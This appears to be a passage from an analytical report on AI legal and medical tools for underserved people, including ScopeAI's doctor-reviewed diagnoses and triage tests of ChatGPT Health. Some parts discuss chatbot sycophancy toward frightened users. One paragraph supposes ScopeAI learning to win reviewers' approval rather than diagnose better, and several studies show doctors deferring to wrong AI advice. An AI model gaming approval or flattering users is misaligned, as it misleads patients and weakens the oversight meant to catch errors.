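Other services suggest that AVA's problems could have been avoided. Beagle+, a legal chatbot run by a non-profit in British Columbia, reached 99 per cent accuracy in legal conversations after repeated testing, according to Runyon. *A Summer of Site Visits* (Frank, 2026) describes a newer tool for courts in Ohio, Arizona and North Dakota that helps people without lawyers prepare court forms. Users can go through it step by step with buttons or ask an AI assistant that draws on the same court-provided material, so they can get help without using the AI.

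### General chatbots in the UK

Many people with a legal problem use neither a court website nor a legal aid office. In *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, the law reform charity JUSTICE reports a survey of 3,287 UK adults that it ran with the Administrative Fairness Lab in December 2025 and January 2026. Of the 1,428 respondents who had been in a legal dispute in the past two years, 233 (16.3 per cent) had asked a chatbot for help with it.

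Only 6 per cent of chatbot users, about 14 people, relied on the chatbot alone. On average, chatbot users consulted 3.7 sources, counting friends, search engines and government websites as well as professionals, compared with 1.9 for everyone else with a dispute. Even if the 3.7 includes the chatbot, they used more of the other sources than non-users did. They were also somewhat more likely to have gone to Citizens Advice, a charity that gives free advice, or to a legal helpline.

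Chatbot users were younger and more often male and employed. Among people with a dispute, 26 per cent of 18- to 24-year-olds had used one, compared with 10 per cent of those aged 55 to 64. This fits the prediction that better-placed people take up AI first, and JUSTICE worries that the gap in legal help may widen for women, older people and the unemployed. The survey probably understates the divide because its respondents came from Prolific, an online research panel that people who are rarely online don't join. The quotas matched the population on age, gender and ethnicity, but not on income or education.

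One result does suggest that some people used chatbots instead of solicitors. Of the 233 chatbot users, 33.9 per cent (about 79) had sought a solicitor's advice, compared with 44.6 per cent of the others. At the others' rate, about 104 chatbot users would have done so. With samples of this size, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

There could be other reasons for this. Some people may have turned to a chatbot because they had already found they couldn't afford a solicitor. Young people may have more disputes over refunds and deposits, where a solicitor would cost more than the sum at stake. The survey's percentages aren't adjusted for age or type of problem, and they don't show whether people tried the chatbot before or after ruling out a solicitor. JUSTICE plans follow-up interviews, which could help establish which came first.

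Seventy-seven of the users shared their conversations. They asked the chatbot about their rights and had it draft or improve complaint letters. One wanted a script for a phone call with a bailiff who was chasing council tax. Some already had a lawyer and used the chatbot to check the lawyer's work. One was unhappy to learn that their solicitor had verified a building's height on Google Maps. AI gave these clients a second opinion and a better chance of noticing poor work by their lawyers.

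Others sought comfort by telling the chatbot that they were frightened or asking it to agree that they had a good claim, which invites sycophancy. JUSTICE has not yet assessed the quality of the replies, so the survey doesn't show how often the chatbots were sycophantic, or whether people who followed the chatbots' advice did better or worse.

### Self-help for tenants facing eviction

Researchers have tested cheap legal help most carefully with tenants facing eviction. Unlike most of the people behind the recent rise in self-represented federal cases, who chose to sue, these tenants have to respond to a case brought by a landlord, who usually has a lawyer.

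Daniel Bernal and Andy Yuan ran a trial in an Arizona court before chatbots were available. The team held a design workshop, tested the materials with people who had been evicted, and worked through the law with housing lawyers. They then posted letters to tenants with a link to a website, in English and Spanish. Bernal explained beforehand, in Stanford Law School's *Eviction and the Promise of Self-Help Technologies*, that tenants could use the site to look up their case, identify defences, sign up for text reminders and generate court documents automatically. People now ask chatbots for much of this help.

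The letters did not improve attendance or results. The first account of the trial, Bernal's *Eviction by Design* (2019), reported that tenants who got the help were significantly more likely to owe their landlords more money. A 2025 paper on the trial found harm to particular groups, according to the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *Study finds self-help assistance caused harm for AZ tenants* (2025). Hispanic tenants who got the help were more likely to face a writ of restitution, the order that removes a tenant from the home. Tenants of corporate landlords who got the help were less likely to have the landlord drop the case.

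The researchers' explanation is that some of these tenants had been better off not contesting their cases. Without the help, Hispanic tenants were more likely than others to have their cases dismissed, perhaps because they tended to pay or settle. Corporate landlords often seemed to use the court to collect rent, and dropped the case once they were paid. The website may have encouraged tenants to contest cases they then lost, and some landlords may have retaliated by pressing to have tenants removed from their homes.

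This remains a conjecture, and subgroup results are more likely than overall results to be due to chance. The trial also tested a letter that tenants could throw away, so its findings may not apply well to tenants who used the website seriously. A good chatbot might even have told a tenant that settling was safer. Glover argues that comparing an online form with a competent lawyer is unfair, and that the test should be whether people complete and file more forms with it than with a blank PDF. The trial is still a reason for caution about that test, because a tool could pass it even if its users lost their homes sooner.

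Information may help people more when it directs them to a lawyer. *From Policy to Practice* reports on a low-cost nudge to tenants in a programme that entitles them to a free lawyer. More of them attended their hearings, but the effects on case outcomes were not statistically significant.

Bernal is now testing a similar idea on a much larger scale in Los Angeles. Nearly 92 per cent of landlords there had lawyers in 2023, compared with about 14 per cent of tenants, according to Stanford Report's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court*. More than half the tenants never filed an answer, the document required to contest the case, and about a third of cases ended in default judgment, an automatic loss for failing to respond.

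*Reducing Barriers to Participation in Eviction Court* (Bernal and Caspi, 2026) sets out the plan for 20,000 cases. The last digit of the case number determines which of ten groups, each with about 2,000 cases, a tenant is in. The groups differ in whether the court sends its existing notice or a redesigned one in plainer language, whether the new notice links to the case documents and to an online tool for filing an answer, and whether text reminders follow. The reminders depend on a court order, in force since January, that requires landlords to provide any mobile numbers they have for their tenants, according to Green Filing, an electronic filing service.

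The main outcomes are whether the tenant files an answer, loses by default, gets the case dismissed, finds a lawyer or faces a writ of possession, the order that allows an eviction. About 40 per cent of tenants file an answer under the existing notice. The trial is large enough to detect a rise of about 3 percentage points from the new notice, or 2 from the text messages. A 3-point rise would mean roughly 1,400 more answers a year, based on the 47,000 eviction cases filed in the county in 2023. Given what happened in Arizona, dismissals and writs matter more than the number of answers. If the researchers can link the records, they will also follow how much tenants owe, their credit scores and how soon they move.

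The court was due to send the notices from April to September 2026, and the trial runs until the end of 2027. The researchers have not yet published any results.

This trial does not test AI, although the title of Stanford Report's article suggests it does. The Rhode Center's *LA Superior Court*, the Stanford project's page, lists the AI tools separately from the trial. One will ask people about their situation and direct them to suitable legal help. Another, the Default Judgment Assistant, checks creditors' requests for default judgment in debt cases and flags legal defects for court staff, who still review the requests themselves.

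The assistant could help defendants who would never open a chatbot or read a notice, because they don't have to do anything. But the defendants in these cases have not responded to the court, so if the software and the staff both miss a defect, probably nobody else will point it out.

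## Akido's clinics for homeless and low-income patients

Akido, a Los Angeles company founded in 2015, writes medical software and runs the clinics that use it. Its street medicine teams treat homeless people in encampments and shelters, where software called ScopeAI does part of the work of a doctor's visit. The patient is present but the doctor is often elsewhere, whereas in debt cases the defendant is absent when court staff check the software's findings.

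### The visit and who pays for it

An outreach worker asks the patient ScopeAI's questions. Akido demonstrated this to reporters with an imaginary 56-year-old woman who had trouble breathing, LAist reported. After several follow-up questions, ScopeAI suggested a diagnosis of chronic bronchitis or a related lung disease, along with a chest X-ray, a breathing test and a prescription for an inhaler. The software also writes a log justifying its decisions, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Akido Labs, partners launch AI-powered street medicine program in Bay Area*. A doctor reviews all this remotely, usually the same day, and can change the prescriptions before approving them.

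LAist reports that outreach workers without medical training ask the questions, while Fierce Healthcare describes trained medical assistants and community health workers in that role. The difference matters when a patient has a visible problem that the software's questions don't cover.

Medi-Cal, California's public insurance for people on low incomes, pays for all of Akido's street medicine, which serves about 6,000 homeless people in Los Angeles. Karthik Murali, Akido's head of safety net programmes, told Fierce Healthcare that eight in ten of the people Akido treats have a substance use disorder. Because the patients pay nothing, they can't put pressure on Akido by withholding a fee.

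According to the Center for Health Care Strategies, the programme began in South Los Angeles in partnership with HOPICS, a homeless services agency. At first a part-time clinician treated patients mainly by telehealth. The partners later used state money to fund a full-time doctor specialising in addiction, who saw people both where they lived and remotely. Some of Akido's street patients therefore had a doctor who visited them, and for these patients ScopeAI took over part of that doctor's work. The Center's first recommendation to similar programmes is to hire a full-time doctor.

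### From encampments to a hundred clinics

LAist says Akido's street teams began using the AI in Los Angeles encampments in 2023. Web Summit's *Solving humanity’s healthcare crisis means turning to AI* says instead that research and development ended in 2023 and the first AI-run visit took place in 2024, in cardiology. Both could be right if the street teams started with an early version that did less. But homeless people may not have been the first patients to have a whole visit run by ScopeAI.

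Akido (2026) announced in July that it was building the first "AI-native health system" in the United States, with 100 clinics in California, New York City and Rhode Island, along with virtual care and street medicine. Akido was already running most of these clinics. It launched its clinic network in 2022 and had nearly 100 clinics in May 2025, so ScopeAI has mainly spread through existing clinics.

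The figure of a million patients is less clear. Pennic (2026), in *Akido Unveils First AI-Native Health System Powered by ScopeAI*, writes both that Akido serves a million patients and that it provides access to a million "covered lives". That phrase usually means people whose health plan includes the provider, even if they never make an appointment. Healthcare Innovation's *A Growing Akido Calls Itself ‘First AI-Native Health System’ in U.S* refers to "access to a population of 1 million patients". In January, a press release from Future Communities Institute (2026), a non-profit that works with Akido, had put the number of patients at half a million. The number of clinics hardly changed, so much of the doubling probably comes from a broader definition of "patient". None of these figures is a count of people ScopeAI has questioned.

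Akido doesn't use the system only for poor patients. It also uses it in cardiology, rheumatology and other specialties, accepts commercial insurance and Medicare as well as Medicaid, and has a programme for ride-share drivers in New York. But these patients may be getting a different service. Web Summit describes 45-minute, in-person clinic visits, with a doctor reviewing the AI's plan in real time. The July announcement also presents ScopeAI as a "diagnostic head start" for the doctor. If clinic patients usually see a doctor and street patients often don't, Akido is providing two tiers of service with the same software.

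The evidence doesn't settle whether Akido's care has two tiers, because the company's public figures don't include how often patients with each type of insurance see a doctor in person. Some street patients do see a doctor who uses ScopeAI. One such doctor, Jocelyn Dee, told MedTech Spectrum in *Akido Builds AI-Native Health System Across 100 US Clinics* that it helps her with people who have "no chart and no fixed address".

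### What the company's figures can show

Before the AI, each of Akido's street doctors in Los Angeles and Kern counties could look after about 200 homeless patients at a time. Murali told LAist that the number is now about 350, because doctors spend less time on routine questions and paperwork.

A Google study, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), makes that increase plausible. It tested a similar arrangement with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. An AI system interviewed each patient by text and wrote up the case, and a doctor reviewed it later. The review took about 40 per cent less of the doctor's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. With the same saving, a doctor with 200 patients could handle about 333 (200 ÷ 0.6). In Healthcare Innovation's *AI-Based Platform Supports Community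 Health Workers in Street Medicine Program* (2026), Akido's network chief, Matt Siegler, claims a larger increase, saying that clinicians see 2.5 to 3 times as many patients as before. That would mean cutting the time per patient by 60 to 67 per cent.

With the larger caseload, about 150 more people per doctor now have a doctor, which is access expansion. The first 200 already had one, and if the doctor's hours haven't changed, the average time available for each patient has fallen by 43 per cent. Patients lose nothing if all the time saved was paperwork, as Murali suggests. But doctors also get to know patients by asking routine questions, and it's impossible to tell from the caseload figure whether care got worse.

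Akido also says ScopeAI's top three suggestions include the correct diagnosis 99 per cent of the time. LAist doesn't report how the company decided which diagnosis was correct. If it used the diagnosis that the reviewing doctor approved, the figure partly measures how often doctors agree with the software.

Any diagnostician also scores higher when three suggestions count instead of one. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors diagnosed deliberately difficult simulated cases. Without AI, they included the right diagnosis among up to three suggestions in 62.3 per cent of cases and put it first in 47.8 per cent. With an AI assistant other than Akido's, the figures were 74.6 and 57 per cent, though the improvement in first choices could have been due to chance.

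The most important figure for patients would be how many avoid serious illness. Akido says emergency department visits have fallen. Fierce Healthcare reports its figure as 40 per cent "in some areas", while Pennic reports it as 55 per cent. But people often join a medical programme when they are at their sickest, so some would have gone to hospital less anyway. About three in ten patients have left the programme by six months, and if the calculation leaves them out, the fall will look larger than it should. Neither report compares Akido's patients with similar people outside the programme.

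There appears to be no published independent evaluation of how ScopeAI's patients fare. Pennic reports that Akido tested the software on 203,000 real encounters, using a benchmark called TAMSS, but gives no score. Future Communities Institute is helping to design the evaluation of the expansion into the San Francisco Bay Area. It also brought the partners together, and its director called the programme "a proven model of care" when it launched. Akido's investors include the similarly named Future Communities Capital, and any link between the institute and the firm could make the evaluation less independent.

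Akido has also set up what it describes as an independent AI Clinical Advisory Council, with clinicians, insurers' representatives and patient advocates. Akido (2024) had earlier announced an ethics council with members from Caltech and the University of Southern California (USC). Such councils can ask good questions but can't replace data on patients.

### The argument over testing AI on homeless patients

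Leah Goodridge, a lawyer for tenants, and Oni Blackstock, a doctor who runs the organisation Health Justice, object to the whole approach. "We should not experiment on patients who are unhoused or have low incomes," they wrote in the Guardian, as quoted by LAist. Critics like them argue that homeless patients are especially vulnerable and so need a human clinician.

Brett Feldman, who directs USC's street medicine programme, told LAist about a patient with scabies who had no access to a shower. He would normally have prescribed a shampoo or body wash, but instead he prescribed an oral medicine, with one dose to take immediately and another a week later. He then had to decide whether to hand over both doses and risk the second being lost or stolen, send the patient to a pharmacy, or try to find the patient again. Feldman thinks AI might not have asked about the shower, and that a doctor who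 had never met the patient could not have decided how to handle the second dose.

If an AI recognised the scabies and suggested a body wash, Akido's 99 per cent figure would count that as a success, although the treatment would have been useless without a shower. This would be an ordinary error, not an alignment failure, and Akido could add a question about washing once someone noticed it. An outreach worker at the tent might also mention that there is no shower. Planning for the second dose is harder, because it depends on the patient's reliability and the camp's safety. Frequent visits would help, and Siegler says patients average 2.2 a month. Nobody has published a test of ScopeAI on problems like these.

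The main reply to the critics is that many of these patients didn't have a doctor in the first place. In a survey by the University of California, San Francisco, only 39 per cent of homeless Californians had a primary care provider, and nearly a quarter had been unable to get medical care they needed in the previous six months. The California Health Care Foundation identified just 25 street medicine programmes in the state. For someone who would otherwise see nobody, a same-day prescription after an AI-guided interview could be a large improvement, particularly for opioid addiction. Akido says it can start patients on addiction medication within four hours of first contact.

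Stella Tran, who researches AI companies for an investment fund of the same foundation, adds that if clinics for vulnerable patients are left out, the benefits will go to wealthy communities. Siegler complains that many companies have the technology "but they don't want to deploy it for this population", the opposite of the worry that AI goes to the poor first. Tran also sees risks. For example, software that diagnoses patients accurately in Los Angeles may do worse in the Bay Area. She wants patients to know about the AI and consent to its use.

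These replies justify offering the service to people without a doctor, but not leaving it unevaluated. A proper experiment would protect patients better than an ordinary rollout, because it would require their consent, compare them with similar people and set rules for stopping if patients were harmed. Akido could run one without denying anyone care, for instance by randomly assigning patients either to see a doctor in person at the first visit or to have the ScopeAI interview first.

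### What a doctor's approval can catch

Akido's main answer to safety concerns is that a licensed clinician approves every recommendation. A doctor reading the case remotely can spot a wrong dose, a dangerous combination of medicines or a diagnosis that doesn't fit the symptoms. The doctor is much less likely to notice a symptom that nobody asked about, because it doesn't appear in the notes.

In the Google study, the AI's interviews covered 64.2 per cent of the "red flag" symptoms that examiners had listed for each case. Doctors covered 40.0 per cent, and a separate group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants covered 51.7 per cent. A good clinician wouldn't ask about every symptom listed, so a score below 100 per cent isn't necessarily a failing. The human interviewers were also working under unfamiliar rules that barred them from giving medical advice.

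The same study gives reason to doubt the value of the doctors' review. The reviewing doctors consistently corrected details that the AI had made up. But according to other doctors who knew the right answer, their edits did not improve the diagnosis in 93.3 per cent of the AI's cases, and made it worse in 21.7 per cent. Vedadi and colleagues think the two sets of doctors may have disagreed about what the notes were for. Reviewers also complained that they had too little opportunity to contact patients directly. Overall, cases that began with an AI interview still came out better than those that began with a human one, so in this experiment good results came more from the AI's interview and notes than from the doctors' corrections.

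People who check a machine's suggestions also tend to accept too many of them, which is called automation bias. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. In 48 cases the doctor had been right and the AI was wrong, and the doctor kept the correct answer in 31. Doctors kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no source supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought one did.

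The numbers are small, but they are relevant to ScopeAI's log of justifications, which may help a doctor find a mistake in the software's reasoning or may make the mistake more convincing. The doctors in this experiment also had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. Akido could require the same of its reviewers, although this would use up some of the time the software saves.

Neither training nor experience seems to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan among doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. The 44 participants diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. Those whose ChatGPT suggestions contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those who got correct suggestions, NEJM Clinician reported. (The trial had no group without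 AI, so it can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than none.)

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. When later suggestions were wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced ones. If ScopeAI is right nearly as often as Akido says, its reviewers will have just as much reason to trust it when it is wrong.

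Other results are milder. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent. The 560 include assessments where the AI was right. Calculated the same way, the share in Chanda and colleagues' experiment is only 3 per cent (23 of 736). Time pressure did not make the pathologists give in to wrong advice more often, but it made their errors larger.

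Akido's reviewers may well be short of time. If all 350 patients had 2.2 visits a month, one doctor handling every visit would have about 35 each working day. Checking the AI's work is also harder without the patient there, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify.

The reviews could also affect what ScopeAI learns. Akido says its clinicians' feedback continually improves the software. If that feedback mainly rewards suggestions that doctors approve, ScopeAI could become better at getting approval without becoming better at diagnosis. This would be an alignment failure, and the approval rate would rise as the failure got worse. There is no evidence that this has happened.

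Even this safeguard may not be permanent. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in June that US officials have discussed a way to regulate "independent AI doctors". If regulators allowed AI to treat patients without a doctor's approval, companies paid by public insurance would have a financial reason to drop the review.

### How anyone would learn about harm

Suppose ScopeAI suggests a medicine, the doctor approves it, and it makes the patient dizzy. A patient with a phone and a regular clinic can call the next morning, but someone living in an encampment may have no phone. Feldman points out that homeless patients often have no easy way to reach the doctor or arrange a follow-up. Such a patient may stop taking the medicine, and may not know that software suggested it.

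Outreach workers are the people most likely to find out if something is wrong, because they go back to see patients. In the original South Los Angeles programme, Akido sent HOPICS weekly data on diagnoses and treatment, staff from both organisations discussed patients together, and a tracker in the medical records showed when prescriptions were due. HOPICS staff work for a separate organisation and may know a patient well enough to notice a problem. Because Akido owns both the clinics and the software, their reports can also reach the developers more directly than complaints about a consumer health chatbot would.

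This only works for patients the teams can find again. A patient who leaves because the treatment did harm may look the same in the records as one who moved to another city. To tell them apart, Akido or an outside evaluator would have to trace a random sample of the patients who left and check hospital and death records for those they couldn't find.

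## Chatbots as a first step in deciding whether to see a doctor

When a man asks ChatGPT whether his wheezing can wait until Monday, the chatbot is doing triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care and from whom. Nobody reviews its answer, whereas at Akido a doctor reviews what the software suggests for a homeless patient. The chatbot's most dangerous mistake is under-triage, advising less urgent care than the condition requires, because a patient who believes the advice may never see anyone who could correct it.

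### Who asks a chatbot about their health

KFF (2026), a health research organisation, polled 1,343 US adults in February and March. In the previous year, 29 per cent had asked an AI tool about their physical health and 16 per cent about their mental health. About one in six had used AI to help decide whether to get medical care for a physical problem. Far more had consulted a health professional (80 per cent) or a search engine (68 per cent), but AI use is growing. In June, KFF (2026) reported that 29 per cent of adults used it for health information at least monthly, up from about 17 per cent two years earlier.

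Uninsured people were no more likely than insured people to use AI for physical health, but 30 per cent of them used it for mental health, compared with 14 per cent of insured people. Age may explain part of this difference, since young adults are more likely to be uninsured, and 28 per cent of adults under 30 used AI for mental health, compared with 8 per cent of those aged 50 and over.

The overall figure of 16 per cent implies that about one adult in eight was uninsured, so roughly three quarters of the people who used AI for mental health were nonetheless insured.

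Among AI users with household incomes under $40,000, 32 per cent said a major reason for using it was that they couldn't afford to see a professional, compared with 19 per cent of all users. A quarter of the lower-income users cited not having a regular provider. A chatbot may expand these people's access to advice, although many of them could have used a search engine instead. The most common reason in every group was wanting a quick answer.

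Among users who asked AI about their physical health, 42 per cent did not follow up with a doctor. Among those who asked about their mental health, 58 per cent did not follow up with a professional. These figures come from 407 and 234 people respectively, with margins of error of 6 and 8 points, so the share for mental health could be anywhere from half to two thirds. The uninsured are an even smaller group, probably fewer than 200 people in the whole poll. Not seeing a doctor isn't necessarily a bad outcome, since someone who only wanted to know what a cholesterol reading meant may have had no reason to go.

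### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions, on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, began testing it two days later. They wrote 30 cases, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added objective findings such as laboratory results. Three doctors rated the urgency of each case on a four-level scale: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department. For half the cases, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

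The team then varied four details of each case: whether the patient was Black or white, whether they were a man or a woman, whether they mentioned a friend's or relative's opinion of the symptoms, and whether they mentioned an obstacle such as poor insurance or lack of transport. That makes 16 combinations for each of the 60 cases, or 960 answers.

ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 answers (52 per cent), each time advising the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. This became the headline result, but the 64 answers came from only four cases describing two conditions. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. In a supplementary test of strokes, severe allergic reactions and other textbook emergencies, it made no such mistakes in 128 answers. The result is strong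 evidence of a problem with one kind of asthma case, but weak evidence of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general.

The asthma answers are still worrying. ChatGPT Health identified the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing breathing but then discounted it, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

ChatGPT Health also recommended too much care in 65 per cent of answers about non-urgent cases, usually a routine appointment. The rate was 95 per cent when the patient gave only symptoms and 34 per cent when the patient also gave objective findings, such as test results. People without a doctor seldom have recent test results to type in, so ChatGPT Health is more likely to advise them to pay for an appointment they don't need, even if it treats everyone alike.

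A friend's or relative's opinion did influence the advice. In the borderline cases, it raised the share of changed answers from 3.3 per cent (8 of 240) to 13.3 per cent (32 of 240), or roughly one extra answer in ten. Ramaswamy and colleagues give an odds ratio of 11.7 (95 per cent confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), from a statistical model that allows for answers being easier to change in some cases than in others. The raw counts give an odds ratio of only about 4.5.

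Some of these opinions were false alarms and others false reassurance. Of the 40 changes, 21 were towards less urgent care, and almost all the answers stayed within the range the doctors had accepted. There was no significant effect in the cases with a single right answer. This is weak evidence of sycophancy, because a relative's opinion isn't necessarily what the patient wants to hear, and a doctor might reasonably give it some weight.

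The most important comparison for lower-resourced users was inconclusive. Mentioning an obstacle to care had no significant effect, but the true effect could be anything from cutting the odds of under-triage to about an eighth to nearly doubling them. The under-triage rate was 17.0 per cent for Black patients and 14.3 per cent for white patients, but the true rate for Black patients could be anywhere from 8 percentage points lower than for white patients to 14 points higher. Sex made no significant difference either. The researchers plan to test use in languages other than English, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

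Many uninsured people use AI for mental health, so the results on suicide risk may matter more to them than those on asthma. ChatGPT Health can display a banner that links to a crisis helpline. The banner appeared in all 16 answers when a 27-year-old patient mentioned having thought about taking a lot of pills, but in none when the same patient also supplied normal blood test results, which have no bearing on the danger. In 10 of the 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts, the banner never appeared.

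### OpenAI's objection and a retest

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study of ChatGPT Health was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, while the researchers asked for an answer after a single message. Ramaswamy and colleagues expected real patients to fare no better, because patients leave out information.

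OpenAI also said that only a limited number of people could use ChatGPT Health at the time. Mount Sinai said in a press release that ChatGPT Health had about 40 million daily users, but Riddle (2026), in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, gives that number for people asking ChatGPT about health and does not mention the separate product.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the original cases. With the original prompt, the models under-triaged the four emergency cases 17 per cent of the time. The rate was 50 per cent when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, and 21 per cent when the models had to answer the same rewritten cases with one letter.

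All the free-text "misses" advised the patient to get medical care the same day, and many added that the patient should go to the emergency department if a particular sign appeared. The scoring counted this advice as the less urgent level, a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Across all 60 cases, the advice in 60 per cent of free-text answers depended on something the patient had to check or report. The measured rate therefore depends heavily on how someone converts a paragraph of advice into a single level of urgency.

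The retest doesn't clear ChatGPT Health, which the researchers couldn't test because it was unavailable in their region. They also used only one of the 16 versions of each case, and ChatGPT Health had originally missed one emergency in four on those versions. But much of the 52 per cent comes from the asthma case, on which doctors disagree. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote that no experienced clinician would delay, whereas a doctor who audited the retest disagreed that the patient had to go to the emergency department.

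Conditional advice is also easier for some patients to follow. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. A patient with a meter at home and a doctor who answers the phone can do all of this. Someone without either may find that no practice will see them that day, so they may get no care if they are told to "see a doctor today" rather than "go to the emergency department."

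Tests of other models in 2026 are more encouraging. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) found that the chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5 per cent. Across all cases, including less serious ones, 97 per cent of the errors were advice to seek more urgent care than necessary. But each message contained every relevant fact and typically ran to more than 500 words, which few people in a crisis would write. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three models on questions about breathing problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, but all three under-triaged some patients.

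OpenAI says in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) that GPT-5.5 Instant is better than its older models at recognising when someone needs urgent care. A panel of doctors also judged that its answers missed fewer warning signs than answers written by other doctors. OpenAI made the model available to people who don't pay for ChatGPT.

### What people get out of a chatbot

People can fail to get the right answer from a chatbot that is capable of giving it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap in a randomized trial with 1,298 UK adults. Each participant imagined being the patient in one or two of ten medical scenarios, then said what care they needed and which conditions they suspected. The trial randomly assigned them to use either one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever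 they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

The models named a relevant condition 95 per cent of the time when the researchers gave them the full scenarios, and about 69 per cent of the time in conversations with participants. Fewer than 34.5 per cent of the participants' final answers included a relevant condition.

Some of the loss occurred because people didn't tell the chatbot enough. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message left out important information, and the participant added more symptoms later in only 7 of those. The rest occurred when people chose among the chatbot's suggestions. It suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and the conditions participants chose were correct only slightly more often.

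Small differences in wording could greatly change a chatbot's advice. Andrew Bean told Riddle about two people who described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain. The chatbot sent one to the emergency department after they called it the worst headache they had ever had. It told the other, who didn't use that phrase, to take aspirin and stay at home. Doctors learn to ask about symptoms that patients don't think to mention.

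People with chatbots were about as good as people without them at deciding what to do next. Participants chose the right level of care 43 per cent of the time, and every group tended to underestimate how serious the problem was. People without chatbots had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. These chatbots were no improvement for someone who would otherwise have searched the web.

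Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, told Riddle that AI advice is "substantially better than nothing", and better than asking a second cousin. The trial doesn't test that claim, because everyone in the comparison group could look things up. The claim matters most for people who can't find or understand good medical websites. Such people were probably rare in the trial, because its participants had signed up to an online research panel.

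The trial took place in 2024, and the models are now old. They already recognised 95 per cent of the conditions when they had all the facts, so more medical knowledge alone would not have closed the gap, though better questions might. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial offered to 5,960 US adults, which compared an ordinary chatbot with versions that followed a set procedure for preparing patients for an appointment. Clinicians rated the structured versions as more thorough, better suited to each patient's circumstances and about equally safe. But all the users were preparing for a visit, so this trial doesn't show whether the same approach helps people decide whether to go.

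Companies will be tempted to test such improvements on simulated patients, which are cheaper than real ones. Bean and colleagues tried this by having an AI play the participant. The simulated patients chose the right care 57 per cent of the time, well above the human rate, and their scores barely predicted which scenarios people would find difficult. *CARE-Bench* (2026) criticises single-message tests because they can't show whether a chatbot changes its advice as the patient reveals more.

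### Care Connect, for patients with insurance

In Massachusetts, insured patients are also getting AI as their first contact with a doctor's practice. Tammy MacDonald, who is in her late 40s and has private insurance, lost her doctor in August 2025 and was running out of blood pressure medicine. She called ten practices. None was taking new patients, though a few offered an appointment in a year and a half or two years.

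Mass General Brigham, the state's largest hospital chain, had just launched a service called Care Connect. MacDonald typed answers to an AI agent's questions for about ten minutes, and the software sent a summary to a doctor, who saw her by video a day or two later. The software also suggests a diagnosis and treatment, according to KFF Health News' *Your Next Primary Care Doctor Could Be Online Only*. Twelve doctors worked remotely for the service, and by mid-December each was seeing 40 to 50 patients a day, or about one every 10 to 12 minutes in an eight-hour day.

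*Can AI fix primary care?*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that about 15,000 of the hospital chain's patients had lost their primary care provider. Patients got the AI because doctors were scarce, not because they were poor. The chain planned to open the service by February 2026 to everyone with health insurance in Massachusetts and New Hampshire, which left out the uninsured. K Health, which built the software, also works with the Mayo Clinic and several other large health systems listed by Atlantic Health.

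Care Connect is therefore more consistent with an explanation based on bargaining power than with the simple claim that organisations give AI to the poor and humans to everyone else. MacDonald could pay for a doctor through her insurance, but she couldn't threaten to go elsewhere when every practice nearby was full. She likes the service and planned to use it while she kept looking for a doctor she could see in person.

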